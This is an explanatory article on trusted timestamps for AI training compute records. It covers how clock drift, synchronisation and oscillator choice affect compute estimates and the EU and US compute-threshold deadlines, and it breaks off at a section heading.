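# Trusted timestamps for AI compute records: clock accuracy, drift, satellite time and governance thresholds

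## What is a trusted timestamp on a compute record?

A trusted timestamp attaches a date and time to a record so that a sceptic can check both the time and whether the record has been altered. In AI governance, the relevant records are logs of which chips ran a training job, when the job started and stopped, and how hard the chips worked. Some rules on advanced AI apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and a direct way to estimate the computation used is to multiply the speed of the chips by the time they ran. Hardly anyone has written specifically about timestamps for AI compute, so most of the relevant knowledge comes from timekeeping and computer security.

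### Training compute

During training, a developer runs a large body of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second.

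*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Union's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons for regulating AI models by training compute. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and so potentially more dangerous. A developer can estimate the amount before training begins and knows it before release. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can potentially check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold catches only well-funded actors. The EU's AI Act uses such a threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

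Erben and colleagues also warn that the link between training compute and capability has weakened, partly because developers now get gains from computation that a model performs while answering. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy", as quoted in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary of EU guidelines by the law firm Slaughter and May. Better clocks affect only whether the compute figure is correct, not how well it indicates capability.

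### Where time enters the estimate

In the annex to those guidelines the European Commission (2025) lists a "hardware-based approach" to estimating training compute. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's technical report on its language models, has a table in that form. With slightly different letters, the formula is:

C = N × t × P × u

Here N is the number of chips, t the time in seconds for which they ran, P the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and u the utilisation, the average fraction of that peak that the chips reached. In a hypothetical run, 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, work for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation. C is then about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold. Because C is proportional to t, an error of 1% in t gives an error of 1% in C.

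Utilisation is often the less certain factor. The larger Thomson model took about 88,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip available for one hour, busy or idle), and its developers put the total at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. A cautious estimate that assumed a uniform utilisation of 30% would have been less than half as large. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another language model, gives an average utilisation of about 21%, but only about 8% for one of the later stages. Average utilisation also depends on which hours are included. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it is 21% while training runs steadily and 18% when the slow warm-up after restarts is included. Applying the 21% figure to all those hours would overstate the total by about one-sixth, far more than any ordinary clock error would.

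The value of u can also depend on t. Developers commonly estimate F, the number of operations that training required, from the size of the model and the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, then divide F by N × t × P to get the utilisation. Putting that u back into the formula cancels t and leaves C = F. A slow clock then doesn't change the total, because it makes t too small and u too large by the same factor.

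The prover is the party that operates the chips and makes claims about them, and the verifier is the party that checks those claims. The verifier has to believe F, however. A verifier who does not accept the prover's account of the model and its data will assume a value for u, or take u = 1 to get an upper bound, and every error in t then becomes an error in C.

### What a compute record contains

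A compute record is a log entry for one stretch of work that lists the chips used, the workload, the start and end times, and the intensity. Cloud companies already collect much of this information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers. Providers log which hardware a customer orders and how long the customer uses it, because they bill for it. They bill for on-demand machines in units that range from seconds to hours. For maintenance, they also measure power consumption and network traffic, and some measure the utilisation of individual chips. They do not normally see customers' code or training data.

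Heim and colleagues derive two kinds of estimate from such data. A theoretical estimate, which is easier to produce, multiplies the hardware's peak speed by the time the customer had it and by an assumed utilisation. An empirical estimate uses measurements, such as counts of the instructions a chip executes, taken from counters inside it. Heim and colleagues judge that a customer would find billing data very hard to alter. This is less reassuring when the AI company owns the data centre, as some do, because no outsider issues the bill.

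Real compute records can contain more than one start and stop. *Piccolo* (2026) describes a campaign of 647 training attempts, each with its own start and stop, that together occupied about 6,300 chip-hours. The developers converted those hours to 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP by assuming a peak of 123 trillion FLOP/s per chip, and noted that the number of operations the chips actually executed depends on the throughput they achieved.

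A record that lacks one of the factors is hard to check. Heim and colleagues illustrate a run of 10^26 operations with about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips working for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but they do not give the chip's peak speed. At the usual figure of about 989 trillion FLOP/s, the total is about 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

### Duration, order and date

The formula needs a duration, but other questions about a training run need different information from the clock. If a rule requires a safety test before a release, the order of the two events matters. If a law applies from a certain day, the date matters. A record can be right about the duration, order or date and wrong about another of the three.

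Suppose a technician sets a server's clock a year off and nobody notices. The log will give the wrong dates for a 30-day run, but it will still show that the run lasted exactly 30 days, because the start and end times are wrong by the same amount and the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

Or suppose the clock starts at the correct time but runs 10% slow. Events on that machine still appear in their true order, because the clock only moves forwards, but the log records a 30-day run as lasting 27 days.

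Timestamps are most likely to put events in the wrong order when they come from different machines. Suppose two servers both keep within a second of UTC (Coordinated Universal Time, the world's reference), so the date in each log is right. One saves a finished model at 12:00:00.6, and the other begins testing it 0.3 seconds later. If the first server's clock is half a second fast and the second's is half a second slow, the logs record the test at 12:00:00.4 and the model at 12:00:01.1, so the test appears to begin before the model was saved. Nasrullah and Anwar (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of clock security, describe the same problem in databases. If two events are closer together than the clock's uncertainty, their order can't be proved, and Google's Spanner database deals with this by processing only transactions that are far enough apart. Training runs last days or months, so errors this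 small will rarely matter to a regulator.

Hardware can supply these kinds of evidence separately. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a monotonic counter, a component whose value can only increase and is retained when power is lost. It can establish the order of events without dating them. A secure meter would count how many operations were performed, but not record when. To record a date, the chip needs a real-time clock calibrated to actual time.

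### From crystal to signature

Several layers produce the time in a log. The lowest is an oscillator, often a quartz crystal, which supplies only a regular beat. A counter in the processor adds up the beats since the machine was last switched on. The resulting count has an arbitrary starting point and a unit that varies from machine to machine.

The operating system converts the count into a time of day by dividing it by the crystal's nominal frequency and adding the result to a known time, which it has obtained over the network. If the crystal beats 10 million times a second, 36 billion beats after 09:00:00 the time is 10:00:00. The software updates this clock at regular intervals. To get the time between updates, it reads the counter and adds the time represented by the beats since the last update.

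All this assumes that the crystal runs at its nominal frequency, but a change in temperature is enough to shift that frequency. If the crystal in the example runs ten parts in a million too fast, the clock reaches 10:00:00 about 0.036 seconds early, and the error keeps growing. The computer periodically compares its clock with a reference and corrects the offset, which is the difference between its reading and UTC. In the Network Time Protocol, the internet's standard method, the computer sends a request to a time server and estimates the reply's travel time as half of the round trip. A satellite receiver instead picks up a broadcast and sends no request.

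Synchronisation brings a computer's clock into agreement with the rest of the world, but it relies on messages that somebody else may handle. The computer estimates the delay each way by halving the round-trip time. If the request takes 10 milliseconds and the reply 90, the estimate is 50 each way, and the clock is set 40 milliseconds behind.

Anyone with write access to the log can change an entry, but a digital signature makes such changes detectable. The device computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, from the record and its time. It then signs the hash with a private key that should never leave the hardware. A verifier with the matching public key can confirm which device produced the entry and that nobody has altered it since. O'Gara and colleagues propose such signatures for measurements of compute. They also point out that the output of any secure module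 can't be trusted if its input is corrupt, even if the module itself worked correctly. For example, a device whose clock is wrong will produce a valid signature for the wrong time.

### How clocks go wrong

Nasrullah and Anwar write that a sound clock never runs backwards, keeps a constant rate, matches the reference clock's rate, and counts from the same starting point as the reference clock (they give 1 January 1970). They group the failures into "time travel" (jumps), "time warping" (wrong speed) and "increased uncertainty" (loss of precision).

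A little algebra connects these failures with duration, order and date. Write the clock's reading at true time s as

R(s) = a + r × s + e(s)

where a is the error in the starting point, r the rate (exactly 1 for a perfect clock) and e(s) a small fluctuating error. A jump changes a, a wrong speed changes r, and a loss of precision widens the range of e. The measured length of a run from s₁ to s₂ is then

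R(s₂) − R(s₁) = r × (s₂ − s₁) + e(s₂) − e(s₁)

The term a cancels, which is why the server with the wrong year still timed its run correctly. It cancels only if it is the same at the start and end of the run. If the clock jumps during the run, the measured duration is wrong by the full size of the jump.

| Failure | Property it breaks | Effect on the record of a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | Never runs backwards; same starting point | A jump back of one day during the run leaves 29 days in the log, and later events can carry earlier times |
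| Wrong speed | Rate matches the reference | A clock that is 10% slow shows 27 days; order on that machine survives, and the date slips further every day |
| Increased uncertainty | Constant rate | Duration stays nearly right; events close together lose their order |

The clock errors in the table affect a compute total very unequally. A scatter of one second at either end of a 30-day run changes C by less than one part in a million, but the error from a jump or a clock running at the wrong speed has no natural limit.

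### Error, attack and self-interest

A timestamp can be wrong by accident, for example because a clock's crystal drifts, a technician mistypes, or a server restarts without a network connection. In these cases, the prover has no reason to hide the fault and will usually help to correct it.

When the attacker is an outsider, the prover is the victim and still wants the right time. Nasrullah and Anwar distinguish attackers by whether they can reach the physical device, the privileged software on it, or a piece of network equipment between the device and its time server. Defences against these attackers depend on the owner's cooperation, since the owner installs the updates and controls physical access.

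That cooperation is missing when the prover gains from a wrong date. A chip owner may have all three kinds of access at once without breaking in. In a similar case from Nasrullah and Anwar, a person accepts unfavourable terms in an electronic contract to beat rival bidders. Before signing, they set their own device back to a time when the terms did not yet include the unwelcome clauses, so they can later plausibly claim never to have agreed to them. Telling such a person to secure the clock is pointless. O'Gara and colleagues look instead to trusted execution environments, areas of a processor meant to protect code and data from the machine's own operator, so that a regulator need not assume that the operator's reports are truthful. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of compute workloads among the field's unsolved tasks.

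Backdating a record means giving it a time earlier than the true one, and postdating it means giving it a later one. A developer might backdate a safety test so that it seems to precede a release, or postdate the moment when a run crossed a threshold to gain some days before a notification is due. Using both can make a run look shorter. In the invented example with 10,000 chips, postdating the start by one day and backdating the end by one day cuts the recorded run from 30 days to 28. The calculated total falls from 1.04 × 10^25 to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold, even though the entries about the chips and their speed are accurate. The log would show the chips idle for the missing 480,000 chip-hours.

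## Which dates do compute thresholds depend on, and how exact must they be?

Whether a wrong date matters depends on the rule the record is meant to satisfy. The EU's AI Act attaches duties to several dates: the day a model's training compute passes a threshold, the day its developer learns that it will, and the day the model first becomes available in the EU. California and New York attach duties mostly to releases and safety incidents. Most of the deadlines in these laws are days or weeks long, and an ordinary computer clock errs by seconds or minutes over that time.

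### The European threshold and the two-week notice

The Act presumes that a model is one "with systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider, which the Act defines as the company or other body that develops it and offers it under its own name, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

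The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744 but did not change this threshold. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026, still sets it at 10^25 FLOP. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendment neither suspends nor defers the duties for general-purpose models.

The threshold may change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the threshold as "currently under review". The Commission can change it by a delegated act, a form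 of secondary legislation that takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period they can extend by three more. If the threshold changed during a long training run, the date the run passed the old figure could be disputed.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, also current to 27 July 2026, the provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". Providers usually know this before the model meets the threshold. Companies reserve chips long before they use them, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate the total compute before they start the large pre-training run, the main run in which a model acquires its general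 capabilities. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking its actual and expected compute throughout the model's development.

The deadline therefore often depends on the date of a planning document, not on the chips' clocks. Suppose a provider plans a 25-day run that will stay below the threshold, then decides on day 20 to extend it to 35 days, which will take it over the threshold. The two-week deadline falls on day 34. If the provider could claim that it noticed only when the total passed 10^25 FLOP, on about day 29, it would have until day 43.

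EU law also counts such periods in whole days. Under Regulation 1182/71, the general rule on time limits, the day of the triggering event doesn't count, and the period ends with the last hour of the final day. If that day falls on a weekend or public holiday, the period ends with the last hour of the next working day. A clock that is four minutes wrong can change the deadline only if the event happened within four minutes of midnight.

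The date of crossing also matters when a provider argues that its model, despite the compute, poses no systemic risk. If the European Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, however long the dispute took. They also apply from that moment if the provider fails to notify and the Commission designates the model itself. A regulator would want to know that date, because it determines which safety work was already due. Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, have been possible since 2 August 2026.

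The Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so they are the best available guide to what a record has to contain. They are not binding, however, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Which hours count

The European Commission generally wants providers to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities as "cumulative" training compute, including fine-tuning after the main run. This also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

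The compute counted toward a threshold excludes safety tests, exploratory research, failed experiments with synthetic data, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs teach the new one, even when this work runs on the same chips. A log that gives only the start and end of each job doesn't show which hours count. It also needs to label each job's workload, and there has to be some reason to trust the label.

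How the computation is labelled can shift the crossing date by days. If a cluster spends four days generating private synthetic data and then starts the main run at the same rate of computation, the model reaches the threshold four days earlier than one would calculate from the record of the main run alone.

An accurate counter inside a chip can also give a total higher than the one that counts legally. Developers often discard intermediate results (activations) to save memory and compute them again when needed. The guidelines exclude this repeated work. For large dense language models, they approximate training compute as six operations per parameter per token. Two are for the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and four are for the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, the chips execute eight operations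 for every six that count, so the counter would exceed the legal total by a third even with a perfect clock.

When the number of chips changes during training, the guidelines have the provider calculate the compute for each period separately and add up the results, so every change needs its own timestamp. The provider must also count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. Many chips run about twice as fast at lower precision, so a record that uses the wrong peak speed for part of a run can be wrong by a factor of two for that part.

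### August 2025 and older models

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers that had placed a model on the EU market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The 2026 amendment changed other paragraphs of Article 111 but not the one that sets this deadline.

The date that matters here is when the model first became available on the EU market, for example through a download or an online interface, not when it was trained. A company that finished training in June 2025 and released the model in September gets no extra time. If a provider had trained, was training or was planning a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025 for later release, the European Commission expected the provider to notify it within two weeks of that date.

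For a release close to the cut-off, the time zone would matter more than the clock's accuracy. At 23:00 UTC on 1 August 2025, it was already 01:00 on 2 August in Brussels.

Training dates may also help show whether a model is new. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it applies the 2027 deadline to older models throughout that lifecycle. Providers therefore have an incentive to present a new model as a continued version of an old one. That claim would be hard to defend if trustworthy records showed a new large pre-training run starting in, for example, January 2026. The guidelines do not discuss this use of compute records, but it follows from their definition of the lifecycle.

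### Modified models

As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute that went into the original. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall well short of this. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at one-third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The Commission normally regards a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose if its compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP.

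A ratio of two estimates is less certain than either estimate. If a modifier calculates a ratio of one-third, and each total may be 30% too high or too low, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.62. Better clocks would not noticeably narrow that range. The duration of the modification matters more when the fixed amounts apply, because a large cluster can reach the smaller amount in a couple of hours.

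### State laws and the lapsed federal scheme

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times Europe's, and counts both integer and floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. A company falls under the law once it has begun training a model for which it has used, or intends to use, that much compute. As in Europe, the compute a company plans at the start can therefore matter as much as the compute it later uses.

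SB 53 has no equivalent of the two-week notice for crossing the threshold. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year have further duties, such as publishing any material change to their safety framework within 30 days.

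New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended version closely follows California's law and keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A developer applying Illinois's SB 315, another state measure on frontier AI, would likewise need to find in its text which operations count towards the total and which event starts each deadline.

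The US federal government briefly had its own reporting scheme. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also have covered plans for the following six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Because the cluster threshold was a rate, a regulator could have checked it by counting chips (about 101,000 of them at 989 trillion FLOP/s each) without knowing how long they ran.

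### A run that crosses after 29.3 days

Take a cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, which is the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation the cluster performs

10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 3.96 × 10^18 FLOP/s

and so it reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 2.53 million seconds, or 29.3 days. For the American threshold of 10^26 it would need about 293 days.

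If the clock runs 100 parts per million (ppm) slow, a generous allowance for the drift of an ordinary quartz crystal, it loses about 250 seconds over 29.3 days. The recorded crossing is then a little over four minutes late, and the total is off by 0.01%.

The Commission accepts far larger errors. Providers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. On this cluster, 30% corresponds to 8.8 days of training, and a clock would have to run 300,000 ppm slow to use up the whole margin. Providers also report the total to two significant figures, which loses more precision than clock error does. A reported total of "1.0 × 10^25" covers 0.995 to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, a span of about 1.6 days of training.

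| Source of error | Error in the total | Equivalent running time |
|---|---|---|
| Clock 100 ppm slow | 0.01% | 4 minutes |
| One minute missing at each of 647 restarts | 1.5% | 11 hours |
| Rounding to two significant figures | up to 5% | 1.5 days |
| True utilisation 35% instead of 40% | 12.5% | 3.7 days |
| The Commission's margin | 30% | 8.8 days |

The 647 restarts come from the Piccolo training campaign, which used far fewer chips. A one-minute error is harmless in a single long job, but such errors can add up when a job restarts hundreds of times and every error falls in the same direction.

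Utilisation affects the crossing date much more. At 35% the cluster would cross after 33.4 days, and at 45% after 26.0. A verifier who doesn't trust the prover's figure at all and assumes 100% would put the crossing at 11.7 days. The Commission's worked examples also assume a utilisation figure. For one language model, it took 370,000 chip-hours from the developer's published description, assumed 50% utilisation and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The calculation uses no dates. If the true utilisation was 40%, the total is a quarter too high.

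If the errors in utilisation and time are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. With a 12.5% error from utilisation and 0.01% from the clock, the combined error is 12.500004%. A perfect clock would reduce it only to 12.5%.

The 30% margin is the largest error allowed, and many providers can be much more accurate. After training, a developer can calculate the number of operations from the model and its data, without a clock. The margin exists largely because compute is difficult to estimate before training ends. It doesn't change the legal threshold. An estimate of 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP may be within the margin even though the true total has already reached the threshold of 10^25, so a provider with an estimate that close has reason to keep measuring. Providers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty, which a regulator can check when a total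 is just below the threshold.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

Regulators and inspectors could use dated records for several other purposes, some of which need much more accurate clocks. Unlike some financial regulation, AI law sets no clock standard for any of them. The accuracies below come from the legal periods above and simple arithmetic.

| Purpose | Accuracy that suffices | Reason |
|---|---|---|
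| EU notification and cut-off dates | The correct day | The law counts whole days |
| Incident reports due in 24 or 72 hours | Minutes | An error of a few minutes is well under 1% of the period |
| Estimating when a month-long run crossed 10^25 FLOP | Hours | Uncertainty in utilisation amounts to days |
| Chip-hour totals | Minutes at each start and stop | Small gaps add up across many jobs and chips |
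| Matching logs from different devices | Milliseconds or better for frequent messages | The clock error must be smaller than the gaps between events |
| Bounding distance by signal delay | Milliseconds for a region, microseconds for a site | Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond |

The times used to calculate chip-hour totals need to be accurate to the minute because an inspector may add up all the declared jobs and compare them with the capacity of the known chips. One minute on 10,000 chips is 167 chip-hours. That hardly matters in a run of 7 million chip-hours, but the total for a cluster that starts a new job every hour could be off by 3% if each job's start and end times were both wrong by a minute.

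The clock accuracy needed to match logs depends on how often events occur. Suppose one device records sending a message, another records receiving it after a negligible delay, and each clock is within ε of UTC. The two timestamps for the same message can differ by up to 2ε. If messages are sent at intervals of g, the timestamps of two neighbouring messages can be as little as g − 2ε apart. An inspector can reliably pair the two records of each message only if 2ε is less than g − 2ε, so ε must be less than g/4. With a message every 10 milliseconds, each clock must be within 2.5 milliseconds of UTC. To match training steps that take 10 seconds each, each clock need only be within 2.5 seconds.

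In distance bounding, a verifier sends a chip an unpredictable challenge and measures the time T until the answer arrives. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can't be further away than c × T / 2, where c is the speed of light. A one-millisecond error in T changes this limit by about 150 km, and a one-microsecond error changes it by about 150 metres. Delays in the network or the chip also lengthen T and increase the limit. The verifier does the timing, so the chip's clock can be wrong by years without affecting the result. The verifier's clock can also have the wrong date, as long as it measures short intervals precisely.

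### Precise clocks and honest clocks

Of the purposes in the table, only matching frequent messages and bounding distance need precise clocks. For the rest, an ordinary computer clock is good enough if somebody corrects it occasionally and nobody tampers with it.

To bring a 35-day run on the example cluster below the European threshold, a prover would have to hide at least 5.7 days, or 16% of the run. That is more than 1,600 times the error of the clock that runs 100 ppm slow. Ordinary drift can't explain a discrepancy that large, so an inspector who found one could immediately look for a broken clock, a bookkeeping mistake or deceit. Finding the discrepancy is harder, and a second record that the prover doesn't control would help more with that than a better oscillator.

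The date a provider knew it would cross the threshold is even harder to establish. A trusted timestamp on a planning estimate shows that the provider had the estimate by that day. It can't show that nobody at the company had done the same calculation a month earlier, and the provider benefits from the later date because it postpones the deadline. Other documents would help more. For example, a signed contract to rent the 10,000 chips for 60 days, enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, would be strong evidence that the provider knew when it signed that it would cross the threshold.

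## How far do clocks drift, and how often must they be synchronised?

How often a computer clock needs correcting depends on how fast it drifts and how large an error the record may contain. An uncorrected quartz clock can gain or lose about one to nine seconds a day. Keeping it within a second of UTC therefore takes one to nine corrections a day, and keeping it within 100 microseconds takes a correction every one to ten seconds.

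### Why quartz drifts

A quartz oscillator contains a small piece of crystal that deforms slightly when a circuit applies a voltage, and produces a voltage when it deforms. The circuit uses both effects to keep the crystal vibrating. The frequency depends on the crystal's size, shape and stiffness, so anything that changes these changes the speed of the clock.

From hour to hour, temperature is usually the main cause of clock drift, because heat changes the crystal's size and stiffness. A training run heats its servers, so their clocks may run at different rates when the chips are busy and when they are idle.

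Ageing shifts an oscillator's frequency more slowly. RF Essentials' *Frequency Control*, an engineering glossary, attributes ageing to contamination and to the gradual relaxation of mechanical stress in the crystal, and gives a rate of 5 ppm a year for an ordinary oscillator.

The supply voltage has a smaller effect. The crystal's frequency depends slightly on the circuit around it, whose electrical properties shift with the voltage. Engineers use a similar effect on purpose to tune voltage-controlled oscillators.

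A steady error does little harm once somebody has measured it. If a crystal always runs 40 ppm fast, software can subtract 40 microseconds from every second. Software can't correct variation in the rate this way, because the rate changes with the machine's temperature, which nobody can know in advance.

### From ordinary quartz to rubidium

More expensive oscillators mainly reduce the effect of temperature. A temperature-compensated crystal oscillator (TCXO) has a circuit that offsets the frequency change expected at each temperature. An oven-controlled crystal oscillator (OCXO) has a heater that holds the crystal at a temperature where small variations barely affect its frequency. A rubidium clock continually corrects a quartz oscillator against a microwave frequency that rubidium atoms respond to.

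The table's accuracy and power figures come from *Oscillators a basic training*, a set of slides by the oscillator manufacturer IQD Frequency Products. The ageing figures come from RF Essentials and, except for ordinary quartz, also from the tutorial *Introduction to Quartz Frequency Standards*.

| Oscillator | Accuracy (± ppm) | Ageing (ppm a year) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quartz | 10 to 100 | 5 | 0.05 W |
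| TCXO | 0.05 to 5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.05 W |
| OCXO | 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.005 to 0.05 | 1 to 5 W |
| Rubidium | 0.0005 | 0.0002 to 0.001 | 5 W |

The two sources give ageing rates for OCXOs that differ by a factor of ten, perhaps because they describe different grades of product. At either rate, an OCXO ages far more slowly than ordinary quartz.

According to IQD Frequency Products, a commodity quartz oscillator costs between 10 cents and $1, an OCXO $100 to $1,000, and a rubidium oscillator $500 to $5,000. Fitting an OCXO to each of 10,000 AI chips would therefore cost $1 million to $10 million, and the heaters would draw 10 to 50 kilowatts. Putting good clocks in a few time servers and synchronising the other machines to them is much cheaper. Nasrullah and Anwar list TCXOs with network synchronisation as the typical time source in data centres.

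### How long a clock can go uncorrected

Let e₀ be the error that remains immediately after a synchronisation, and r the drift bound, the largest drift rate the clock is assumed to have. After a further time t, the error is at most

E(t) = e₀ + r × t

If a record may be wrong by no more than Emax, then e₀ + r × t must not exceed Emax. Rearranging gives the longest permitted synchronisation interval:

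t = (Emax − e₀) / r

If a clock drifts at 15 ppm and the error left after synchronisation (e₀) is close to zero, it stays within one second of the correct time for 1 / 0.000015 ≈ 66,700 seconds, or 18.5 hours. If each synchronisation leaves an error of 0.2 seconds, this falls to 14.8 hours. If it leaves an error of more than a second, synchronising more often cannot keep the clock within the one-second limit.

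The next table applies the formula to the worst accuracy in each oscillator's range, again with e₀ near zero.

| Drift bound | Interval to stay within 1 second | Interval to stay within 100 microseconds | Error after 90 days alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ppm (ordinary quartz) | 2.8 hours | 1 second | 13 minutes |
| 15 ppm (usual assumption for a synchronised computer) | 18.5 hours | 6.7 seconds | 117 seconds |
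| 5 ppm (TCXO) | 2.3 days | 20 seconds | 39 seconds |
| 0.05 ppm (OCXO) | 231 days | 33 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| 0.0005 ppm (rubidium) | 63 years | 2.3 days | 0.004 seconds |

*Network Time Protocol Version 4* (Mills, Martin and colleagues, 2010), the protocol's specification, assumes 15 ppm as the worst case for a clock that has been synchronised and then loses contact with its time servers, a situation engineers call holdover. This figure is well below 100 ppm because the software has by then measured the crystal's steady error and corrected for it.

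Many clocks drift less than this bound. Mills and colleagues put the protocol's precision at a few tens of milliseconds even when a computer corrects its clock only every 36 hours, whereas a drift of 15 ppm could add up to 1.9 seconds in that time. Other clocks drift more. In *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025) measured drift of about 110 to 210 ppm inside trusted execution environments, where the software had calibrated the clock over intervals of about a second.

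### When the bound fails

The bound holds even if the clock's rate varies, as long as the error in the rate never exceeds r. An old or overheated crystal can exceed it. If r is 15 ppm, a crystal that runs 14 ppm slow and ages by 5 ppm a year in the same direction will pass that limit after about ten weeks. From then on, the clock's true error grows faster than the formula allows.

Mills and colleagues give a fuller model that includes ageing. If R is the initial error in the rate and D the speed at which that error changes, the offset after a time t is

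offset = initial offset + R × t + ½ × D × t² + random error

They add that the D term, which represents ageing, is usually left out for computer clocks. This is reasonable between frequent corrections, but the term grows with the square of the time. Ageing of 5 ppm a year contributes about 5 seconds over 90 days and about 12 minutes over three years. The table's figure of 63 years for rubidium is unrealistic for the same reason, since ageing of only 0.0002 ppm a year would by itself cause a one-second error in about 18 years.

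Even a constant ageing rate is a simplification. Microwave Journal's *Selecting quartz oscillators with high frequency stability vs temperature* recommends a linear model of an OCXO's frequency change only for short intervals, such as hours.

The formula also has no term for jumps, which can happen however good the oscillator is. If the last synchronisation set the clock wrongly, the true e₀ is larger than assumed, and every later bound is too small by the difference.

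A device with no network connection may have to rely on the formula for months. Suppose an inspector synchronises a sealed logging device that drifts by at most 15 ppm, then returns after 90 days and finds it 60 seconds fast. On day 45 it could have been at most 58 seconds fast or slow. It could have gained at most another 58 seconds in the remaining 45 days, so on day 45 it must already have been at least 2 seconds fast. The inspector now knows that the clock was between 2 and 58 seconds fast that day, and can subtract 30 seconds from the day's timestamps to make them accurate to within 28 seconds instead of 58, provided that the clock did not jump.

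### Setting a clock over a network

A two-way exchange between a computer (the client) and a time server produces four timestamps:

- T₁: the client sends its request, by the client's clock
- T₂: the server receives it, by the server's clock
- T₃: the server sends its reply, by the server's clock
- T₄: the client receives it, by the client's clock

Let θ be the amount by which the server's clock is ahead of the client's, and let the request take d₁ and the reply d₂ to travel. Then

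T₂ − T₁ = θ + d₁

T₃ − T₄ = θ − d₂

Averaging the two equations gives

½ × [(T₂ − T₁) + (T₃ − T₄)] = θ + (d₁ − d₂) / 2

The left-hand side contains only known timestamps, and the client uses it as its estimate of θ. The estimate is wrong by half the difference between the two delays, so it is exact if they are equal.

The client can also calculate the total travel time, which excludes the time the server spent preparing its reply:

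δ = (T₄ − T₁) − (T₃ − T₂) = d₁ + d₂

Since neither delay can be negative, their difference can't exceed δ, and so the error in θ can't exceed δ/2.

Suppose the client's clock is 200 milliseconds slow, each message takes 30 milliseconds and the server replies after 1 millisecond. If the client sends its request at noon by its own clock, timestamps T₁ to T₄ are 0, 230, 231 and 61 milliseconds after noon. The estimated offset is ½ × (230 + 170) = 200 milliseconds, which is correct. If something delays the reply by 100 milliseconds, T₄ becomes 161 and the estimate falls to 150, so the client sets its clock 50 milliseconds behind the server's. The measured round trip is now 160 milliseconds, so the client can work out that the error is at most 80 milliseconds, but not its exact size.

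The client can't calculate the true offset from the four timestamps, because they give only two equations for three unknowns (θ, d₁ and d₂). If θ and d₂ each increase by x and d₁ decreases by x, all four timestamps stay the same, so the client can't distinguish the two cases as long as both delays remain positive. Repeating the exchange averages out random delays, but a request that always takes a longer route than the reply causes the same error every time.

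### NTP, NTS and PTP

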